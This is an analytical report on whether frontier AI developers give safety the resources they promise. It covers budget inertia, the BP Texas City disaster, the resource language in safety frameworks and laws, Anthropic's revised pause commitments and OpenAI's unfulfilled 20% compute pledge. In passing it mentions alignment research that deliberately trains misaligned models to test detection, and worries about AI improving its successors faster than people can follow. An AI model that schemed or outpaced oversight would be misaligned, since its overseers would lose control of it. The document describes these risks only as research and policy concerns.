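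The study found that spending on clean energy was "opaque" as well as "insignificant". In a press release from Kyoto University (2022), Trencher explained that the companies did not disclose how much they invested in clean energy. The team had to rely on third-party data, could get none for 2018 onwards, and found that each company defined clean energy in its own way. The study is good evidence that spending was small for most of the decade, but its investment data stop too early to show whether spending followed the newest pledges.

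### Why money stays where it is

An executive can sincerely announce a new priority and then find, a year later, that the budget has hardly changed. Joseph Bower (1970) followed investment projects through a large, diversified American company and explained how this happens in *Managing the Resource Allocation Process*. Proposals started with people close to a particular product or plant who noticed a problem in their own operations. Middle managers then chose which proposals to support. A failed project would hurt their careers, so they backed those that looked likely to succeed by the company's usual measures. Top executives approved nearly every proposal that reached them. Their main influence came earlier, through how they measured and rewarded the managers below them.

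Suppose the chief executive of an AI company says safety comes first but still judges managers by whether their products launch on time. Few managers will risk their standing by requesting a lot of compute for safety. The chief executive may approve every safety proposal she sees and still wonder why so little money has gone to safety.

In *How to Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is*, written for the consultancy McKinsey, Stephen Hall, Dan Lovallo and Reinier Musters (2012) examined how more than 1,600 American companies divided capital among their businesses between 1990 and 2005. Allocations usually changed little. The correlation between one year's allocation and the next was 0.92 across the sample and 0.99 for about a third of the businesses. A company with a good strategy has little reason to change its allocation, and the researchers did not check which companies had announced new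 priorities. But companies that moved more capital earned higher returns for shareholders, which suggests that many of the others moved too little.

When most of a budget carries over from year to year, even a generous decision takes time to change it much. A hypothetical company has a fixed annual budget of 100, of which safety gets 5. Each year, every department starts with 95% of what it had the year before, and managers compete for the remaining 5. If safety wins 40% of that contested money each year, its budget rises to 6.75 in the first year, 8.4 in the second and 10 in the third. Doubling takes three years, even though safety wins a far larger share of the contested money than the 5% it had of the original budget.

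This excuse is weaker for AI developers than for most organizations. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumed, three quarters of a developer's compute a year from now will be new. Some of it may already have a purpose, but a developer that wanted to favour safety could give it some of the new chips without taking any away from anyone else.

Managers may also disagree about what a policy requires. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure departed from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did it deliberately, particularly when outsiders knew much less than they did. In other companies it was unintentional, although the two can look the same from outside. This happened when outsiders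 wanted conflicting things, managers read the situation differently, and each part of the company responded in its own way.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that helped make higher-octane petrol. For more than three hours they pumped liquid into a tall tower while none flowed out. A badly calibrated instrument showed the level falling, and a warning alarm failed. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and ignited. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead were in or near office trailers close to the unit.

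BP's stated goals were no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, compared such commitments with the company's actions. In its final report, published in 2007, the board concluded that cost-cutting, underinvestment and production pressure from BP's senior executives had weakened protection against major accidents at one of the company's refineries.

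The cuts began in the 1990s under Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. After merging with Amoco, BP aimed to cut the budget by 25% in 1999 and sought another 25% cut for 2005, although much of the equipment was in poor repair. The Board linked spending decisions to particular weaknesses on the day of the accident. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator for practising a dangerous start-up. Those on duty were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

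A flare would have safely burned off vapour escaping through the vent stack, and the companies' standards called for one whenever they made major changes to such equipment. In 1997 Amoco replaced the old stack and its drum with similar equipment but did not add a flare. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting one, but the company chose a cheaper option.

These decisions didn't require anyone to reject the safety goal. A demand to cut a whole budget by a quarter will apply to safety spending unless someone exempts it, and training and spare equipment are tempting to cut because most years pass without an explosion. Managers could also point to a low rate of personal injuries, but that rate counted injuries such as falls and cuts, and gave little warning of an explosion. The Board also found that staff had marked safety requirements as met when they weren't. The refinery therefore had both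 of Bromley and Powell's gaps.

BP said it strongly disagreed with many of the Board's findings. The accident also had immediate causes, such as the faulty instrument, that a larger budget might not have fixed. Still, the Board could demand internal records, which outsiders did not have until after the deaths, and link individual spending cuts to protections that were missing on the day. That is much stronger evidence than a comparison of speeches with company accounts.

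### Can talk pull practice along?

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended companies whose statements about corporate social responsibility (CSR) are more ambitious than their actions. They argued that when a company publicly describes an ideal it hasn't reached, its staff and critics gain a standard to hold it to, and its managers may come to take the ideal seriously by repeating it. If outsiders treated every gap as hypocrisy, companies would promise only what they had already done, and their promises would no longer push them to improve. On this view, a developer that announces an ambitious safety budget and spends only half of it may still do more than one that cautiously announces nothing.

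The argument is theoretical, but some evidence fits it. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly display confidence in a policy also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Responsible Care changed after critics compared its promises with its results. The chemical industry replaced the original codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Those critics would have had less basis for criticizing a company that had promised nothing. However, Lenox told the newspaper that the industry had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

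The pay plans are harder to reconcile with the theory. Westphal and Zajac checked for grants from the year of adoption to the end of their study. Every company that made grants did so when it adopted the plan, and none that left its plan unused at first began using it later. Companies with unused plans also went on to carry out less of their buybacks, so some of them seem to have learned from experience that empty promises were safe.

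Whether organizations spend as they say they will may depend on whether anybody notices when they don't. Investors rewarded companies for pay plans that went unused, so the companies faced no pressure to use them, whereas researchers could use pollution records to embarrass the chemical industry. Aspirational talk should therefore work better when it includes a number that critics can check, and OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge at least included a percentage.

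### When spending did follow

The clearest sign in the pay-plan study was timing, because boards that meant to use a plan funded it at once. Westphal and Zajac saw no obvious reason for a company that intended to make grants to wait. A research budget may legitimately take longer to build up than an executive's award, but an AI developer that pledges resources could assign the first chips the same month. If it assigns none, observers have some reason to worry.

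Companies also carried out more of their announced buybacks when their boards were more independent of the chief executive, because the directors wanted the money to go to shareholders and could insist on it. The equivalent for a safety pledge would be a board that wants the research done and has authority over the budget, rather than one that only receives reports.

Outside pressure was less reliable at getting companies to follow through. Westphal and Zajac found that companies carried out less of their buyback plans when pension funds and other large investors held more of their shares. They suggest that such investors encourage companies to adopt the policy but then don't check closely enough whether it is carried out. Pressure on AI developers to have a safety framework could have the same effect if it stops once the framework is published. The difference between early and late adopters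 of pay plans is another reason for caution, because most developers now face expectations to publish a framework, and in California a legal duty, that the first few to publish did not.

Inspection by someone who can impose consequences looks more promising, although the evidence is a comparison between two industries rather than a controlled test. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute has twice given the government regulator its private assessment of a member. The regulator then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

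## What resources do safety frameworks and laws require?

None of the five largest frontier developers promises a specific amount of compute, staff or money for safety research in its framework. The EU's rules and the laws of California and New York don't require a specific amount either. The frameworks mostly contain conditional commitments. Where the frameworks or laws mention resources, they use words like "sufficient" and "appropriate".

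Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was a small exception for about a year. In the first version, published in September 2023, the rules for testing models included using 1% of compute for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Without enough elicitation, a test could miss a dangerous ability. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker would make. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had found that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. That is a fair point, since a new testing technique may need far less compute than an old one. But an auditor could check the 1% figure against the company's records, and would find it much harder to check whether the company had tried as hard as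 an attacker.

### What the developers promise

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use.

| Developer | Resource named | Quantity | When it would stop or hold back | Who can change the rule |
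|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Sufficient resources" to carry out the policy | None | Delays a "highly capable" model in two situations that depend on its rivals | The board, in consultation with a trust that elects most of its members |
| OpenAI | None specific | None | Withholds a "High" model until it has safeguards; halts development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate ones | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |
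| Google DeepMind | None specific | None | Withholds a model at a critical level until an internal body accepts its safety case | Google DeepMind |
| Meta | None specific | None | Withholds a "high" risk model; stops development at "critical" if it can't reduce the risk | Meta |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | None | Requires models to score below set limits on tests of harmful answers and dishonesty | xAI |

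Anthropic's policy comes closest to addressing how a company allocates resources. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic hopes that public goals will advance work that is otherwise "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource", partly because it can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Bower described this problem, in which managers support projects that look good by the company's usual measures.

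However, Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. One goal is to "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects, but the roadmap sets no budget for them. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good enough. The firm could confirm that an officer oversaw the allocation of resources and still not assess whether the resources were sufficient.

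OpenAI's experience shows that a framework does little to protect a team if it sets no headcount. In 2023 the company's first framework set up a dedicated Preparedness team to assess severe risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the framework had set a minimum headcount or budget, payroll records could have settled much of the dispute.

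A conditional commitment can still require a lot of compute without mentioning any. OpenAI's newest framework is stricter at higher levels of capability, and in September 2026 the company decided that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. A few weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to compute use. That is a substantial ongoing increase, but it reflects only what the monitoring required at the time, and OpenAI could meet the same requirement next year with a monitor that uses less compute. OpenAI's better-known promise of 20% of its compute for safety research came in a separate announcement in 2023 and was never part of the framework.

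OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It offered initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to formalize them. If OpenAI adopts this as a firm rule, a missing safety document could delay a training run, so the company would have good reason to pay people to write one. A critic of the 2025 version had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that its sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Such a rule would have the same weakness if any document counted, however poor its argument.

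Several developers also make their commitments depend on what others do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's "critical" level applies only to a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model that gives attackers nothing they can't already get elsewhere would not reach it.

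### How Anthropic's promise to stop changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Keeping the promise could have been enormously expensive, because rivals could have taken Anthropic's customers while it worked on the missing protections.

For more than two years Anthropic kept the main promise but changed some of the conditions around it. Until October 2024, a model that reached the threshold for copying itself and operating without human help automatically required stronger protections. Anthropic then concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first set, did not need those protections, and changed the requirement to more testing and faster preparation. It also allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments instead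 of three, after finding that frequent testing left teams too little time to test thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections, but it no longer required one set of protections to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that theft mattered less than other routes to the harms in question. The change may have been correct, but it also reduced the resources needed to keep the promise.

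Anthropic made the larger change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. It now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. For example, a demanding security standard, RAND Security Level 4, became a recommendation, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The change therefore mainly affects more capable models that Anthropic has yet to build.

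By July 2026, the policy included a promise to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good overall.

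If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These conditions leave out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic states an intent to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the conditions don't cover, and an amendment in April 2026 made this clearer. The company also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

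The first promise would also probably delay Anthropic by a few months at most. If Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and builds a highly capable model that it can't show to be safe, it must wait. But the promise lapses once a rival catches up, even if nobody has solved the safety problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", in an essay reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

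A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally become 9 times better by some measure in a year, they would have to become 81 times better. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test compares progress with what the company expected and with the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to research. Progress that is steady or slowing overall doesn't meet the test, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

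In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A speedup measured against working without AI tools would not by itself meet the July definition.

### The case for and against stopping alone

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from all developers, so a pause by one may not make anyone safer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

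The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this kind of reasoning in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do, and he supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Raising awareness matters because if a leading company stopped and explained why, governments might act, or staff at other companies might demand the same. Anthropic's argument assumes instead that its rivals would carry on much as before. The disagreement is largely about how others would respond, which nobody has tested.

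Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that some do spread, but argues that by competing for the lead, Anthropic also encourages others to build superintelligence faster. He considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

The policy's history is also a reason to be cautious about relying on any version of it. Anthropic has issued nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. The board must approve each change, but the company can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, without the built-in delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended.

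### Anthropic's voluntary actions in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation and described several steps Anthropic had already taken or would take on its own. The figures in press accounts of these steps are mostly lengths of time, and none is an amount of compute, staff or money.

In the most precise step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. He calls the wait an experiment, and the company may lengthen it.

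The rule restricts how researchers use a new model, but it doesn't reallocate any chips. Capability researchers can continue using the previous model on the same hardware. Safety researchers may use the new one immediately, which effectively gives them a two-week head start. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which counts as capability.

Amodei proposes that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. If a developer trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would cover about 12% of the time between models, while the proposed legal wait would cover 50 to 75%. Häggström points out that 14-day waits for six generations of models add up to only 84 days. He also criticizes Amodei, who favours the longer wait for everyone, for not adopting it without a guarantee that rivals will do the same.

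Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved staff to security and monitoring. The Straits Times reported that these staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Moving staff is better evidence of commitment than a promise to take security seriously, but the newspaper didn't report how many people moved, what they had been doing before or how long they would stay. The number of issues fixed is a poor substitute for these details, since one serious flaw can matter more than many trivial ones.

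Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Amodei calls these actions first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

### Seoul and Brussels

The five largest developers, or their parent companies, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. They promised "sufficient resources", but the document set no minimum amount and created no body to enforce the promise.

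The EU's code of practice includes a promise of "appropriate" staff, money, information and compute. An appendix on testing calls for model evaluation teams to have adequate staff and compute budgets, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey the AI Act, the EU law behind the code, but it can show its compliance another way.

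The code is voluntary, so the European Commission can't fine a company just for breaking it. But it can fine one for failing to meet the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce severe risks, and signatories use the code as evidence that they meet those duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

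The word "appropriate" would be hard to enforce against a company that had made a serious effort. The Commission would have to show, for instance, that 50 evaluators were too few and 80 would have been enough. A case would be easier against a company that had given its evaluators no compute budget, or whose management had never discussed one. The list of four resources helps, because an official can ask for records of each.

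| Instrument | What it requires on resources | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | "Sufficient resources" to carry out the promises | Nobody |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Staff, money, information and compute "appropriate" to the risks | The European Commission, indirectly, through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Nothing specific; developers must follow their own frameworks | California's attorney general |
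| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Nothing specific; developers must follow their own frameworks | New York's attorney general |

### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, differs from the EU code by holding large frontier developers to their own frameworks. A framework must describe certain things, including the internal governance that will ensure the company carries it out, but the company decides most of the content. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

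Amendments have made New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similar to California's law. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws have a revenue threshold of about $500 million, intended to spare smaller developers, though some startups doubt that it will, according to Lawfare.

A law of this kind doesn't require developers to pledge resources, but it can make a pledge enforceable. If a developer's framework promised 10% of its R&D compute to safety research but the developer gave only 3%, the attorney general could sue over the shortfall. If the framework promised "sufficient resources", there would be no clear number to enforce. Because the law doesn't penalize vague promises, a cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to leave the number out.

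Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to cover California's law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The duty to comply might therefore not cover a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

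SB 53 could still apply, because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to be giving 10% of its compute to safety could violate this rule wherever it made the claim, though one that promised to give 10% and later changed its mind would have a better defence. Even if a case succeeded, embarrassment and lost staff could matter far more to the company than the penalty, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

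### What companies could show for their White House promises

Starting in July 2023, before any of these laws took effect, the White House persuaded 16 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as testing, security and safety research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence that the companies had kept these commitments by the end of 2024.

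The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material the companies had published. Two people independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. A company got no credit for work it had kept private, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as inaction.

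One of the two questions most relevant to resources was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. To get credit, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection met this standard. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, did not. Google and Inflection got credit for requiring safety assessments before a launch and for allowing their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Those are mainly signs of authority, so the study offers little evidence that even these two companies had shown how well they staffed or funded their teams.

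Companies did much better on advancing AI safety research, where 12 of the 16 got credit. They only had to show some constructive work, though, because the researchers considered the original promise too vague to support a demanding test. Companies averaged only 17% or 23% on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), which takes spending on security. The study gives both averages, apparently because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another.

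Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a public report, perhaps six months later, on what each company did and whether it would have done so without the commitment. A yes-or-no score can't show either of these for research spending, because a company with a handful of safety papers could get the same score as one with a hundred full-time safety researchers.

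## What became of OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute?

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its existing compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team it had set up to lead that research, and people familiar with the team said the team had never received close to that share. OpenAI maintained that it was keeping the pledge. The public record is more detailed than for any other frontier developer's resource pledge, but outsiders still can't calculate how much compute OpenAI delivered.

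### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a 5 July post about a new research team. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI wrote that the usual methods depend on people supervising the system, and that people won't be able to supervise one far more capable than themselves. It gave itself four years to solve this problem.

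The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". Along the way, it would train models to help judge the work of other models and automate the search for dangerous behaviour. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

OpenAI promised its alignment initiative "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). OpenAI also used the pledge to advertise jobs, following the 20% figure in the opening paragraph of its announcement with an appeal for excellent researchers and engineers.

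OpenAI also made two less prominent statements that became important later. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, and it wrote that the team's work came "in addition to existing work" on making current models such as ChatGPT safer.

### Refused requests and resignations

The main evidence that OpenAI fell short is a Fortune article from 21 May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on about six people familiar with the team. They said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and that the team's share was far below 20%. By their account, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between these reviews, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down.

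According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Fortune. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

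All the sources were anonymous, and Kahn gives no figure for the compute the team actually received. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike supported part of their account under his own name. After resigning in May 2024, he wrote, without giving a percentage, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months and that its research was getting harder to do.

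Former employees also had a strong reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI had required them, when they left, to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticized it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. But the threat existed while the team was short of chips, so the small number of public complaints is only weak evidence that the company was keeping its promise.

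The sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute started. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired Altman, who returned within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. Five sources said the problems got worse after this, and sources also said Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning.

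Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different explanations. If the shortage began in the first weeks, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge. If it began in November, the team may have lost its chips because its access depended on the standing of one executive, who could no longer protect it.

In mid-May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned within days. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a former employee named Campbell testified in court that she had heard at the end of 2024 that the team would be disbanded. Fortune's earlier date is more likely to be right, since it reported the news within days. Campbell also said the company had become less interested in research and more in commercial products, which fits Leike's complaint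 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by thanking him and setting out their own approach to safety. They put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on working out in theory how to control future ones. This approach is defensible, but the 2023 pledge was for research on future systems.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

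On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was devoting to safety research.

OpenAI replied within about two weeks that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. It wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to one team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Altman posted the same publicly. In its reply, OpenAI did not say how much compute safety work had received so far.

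| | Announcement, July 2023 | Reply to the senators, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% of the compute secured by then | At least 20% of the compute secured by then |
| Period | Four years | "Multi-year" |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety |
| Recipients | Superalignment and "many teams" | Safety efforts across the company |

OpenAI had a point about who would receive the compute. In 2023 it promised the compute to a research problem, superintelligence alignment, and wrote that many teams would work on it. Many people read the pledge as a promise to the Superalignment team, understandably, since OpenAI announced the two together, but the text doesn't quite support that interpretation. So the team's low share doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Other teams could have been using large amounts of compute for superintelligence alignment, although OpenAI has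 not identified any.

The change of purpose is harder to defend. "AI safety" includes work to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers, which the original post treated as separate from the new effort. If the pledge covers all AI safety work, OpenAI could count work it was already doing in July 2023, much of which it would have to do anyway to sell its products. It might even count safeguards such as the monitoring that Constantin reported in 2026 as having a 20% overhead, though that figure is unrelated to the pledge.

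The reply also replaced the pledge's four-year period with a "multi-year" one. The original period ends in July 2027, but the new wording sets no date by which OpenAI must deliver the compute.

### How much is 20%?

People who agreed on which research counted could still disagree widely about how much compute OpenAI owed. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

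Readers could also take the pledge to mean 20% of OpenAI's whole computing fleet as it grows. If, for illustration, the fleet tripled every year, from 100 units in the first year of the pledge to 2,700 in the fourth, a fifth of the original fleet would stay at 20 units but fall from 20% of the whole fleet to 0.7%.

The table applies the same growth rate to four readings of the pledge. The middle columns show the share of each year's fleet that would go to the research, and the last column shows the total compute, in units of 1% of the 2023 fleet running for a year.

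| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the whole fleet every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| A twentieth of the 2023 fleet every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1% of the 2023 fleet for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |

The pledge is 40 times as large under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The fleet would produce 4,000 units over the four years, so the pledge could amount to anywhere from 0.5% to 20% of OpenAI's compute. Faster growth would widen the range.

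The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", so it didn't include compute secured later. Many readers seem to have thought it did. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The senators asked about 20% of the company's "computing resources", with no date. Leike's post about "20% of compute" didn't mention the date either. OpenAI could therefore get credit for a much larger promise than it had made.

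Reading the pledge as a fifth of the 2023 fleet every year seems to fit the text best, since a company that dedicates chips to a project for four years would normally let the project use them for all four. The 5%-a-year reading takes a fifth of a single year's output of the 2023 fleet and spreads it over the four years. This reading is strained, but OpenAI never ruled it out.

Fortune's sources compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI's later growth in compute can't explain the shortfall they described. If the pledge meant a fifth of that 2023 compute every year, OpenAI was already well behind in the first year, unless other teams were making up the difference. If it meant only a twentieth each year, the team could have received its full share and still been far below 20%.

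Growth also means that OpenAI could deliver late using a small share of its compute. In December 2026 the pledge has about seven months left, in which the imaginary fleet would produce about 1,575 units. If OpenAI had delivered nothing so far and owed 20 units in total, it could deliver all of them by using 1.3% of its compute for those seven months. Delivering 80 units would take about 5%.

OpenAI could reasonably have planned to use most of the compute late, since it intended to build an automated researcher first and then run it at a large scale. But the team was asking for more compute in its first year and not getting it, which suggests that it had uses for the chips well before that stage.

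### Why falling short was easy

OpenAI never published the total number of chips or chip-hours on which the 20% was based. "Secured" might have meant only chips already running, or it might have included capacity ordered but not yet received. Without the total, even an employee who knew exactly how much compute the team used could not have worked out what percentage of the pledge it represented.

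The lack of a schedule also protected the company, because its leaders decided on compute every quarter and could tell themselves each time that safety research would catch up later. A product team that needed chips for a launch had a deadline, while the pledge did not fall due until 2027. This is an example of time inconsistency, since OpenAI had already used the promise to recruit researchers by the time it had to decide whether to give them the chips.

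Nobody outside the company checked its compute records, and the public learned about the refused requests only because several people risked their jobs or shares to talk to a reporter. OpenAI also faced no penalty if it fell short. It had not put the pledge in a contract or in its safety framework, and California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk was more than two years from taking effect.

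Bad publicity was the only real penalty, and it came too late to help the team. Fortune published its report after Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had decided to disband the team. At least six other safety researchers had left the company in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in its leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly. Losing these researchers may have hurt OpenAI, but there is no evidence that they left because of the compute pledge in particular.

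A better-drafted pledge could have fixed several of these weaknesses. But the team's requests went to executives with other priorities, so even an exact number would not have helped unless someone had the authority to insist on it.

### Did OpenAI mean it?

The shortfall has several possible explanations. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted the publicity and never intended to hand over the chips. They may have intended to, but then found that ChatGPT's customers needed more capacity than planned. Altman and Brockman may have come to think that testing current models was a better use of compute than the team's research. Or the executives who approved the pledge may not have discussed it properly with those who allocated the chips.

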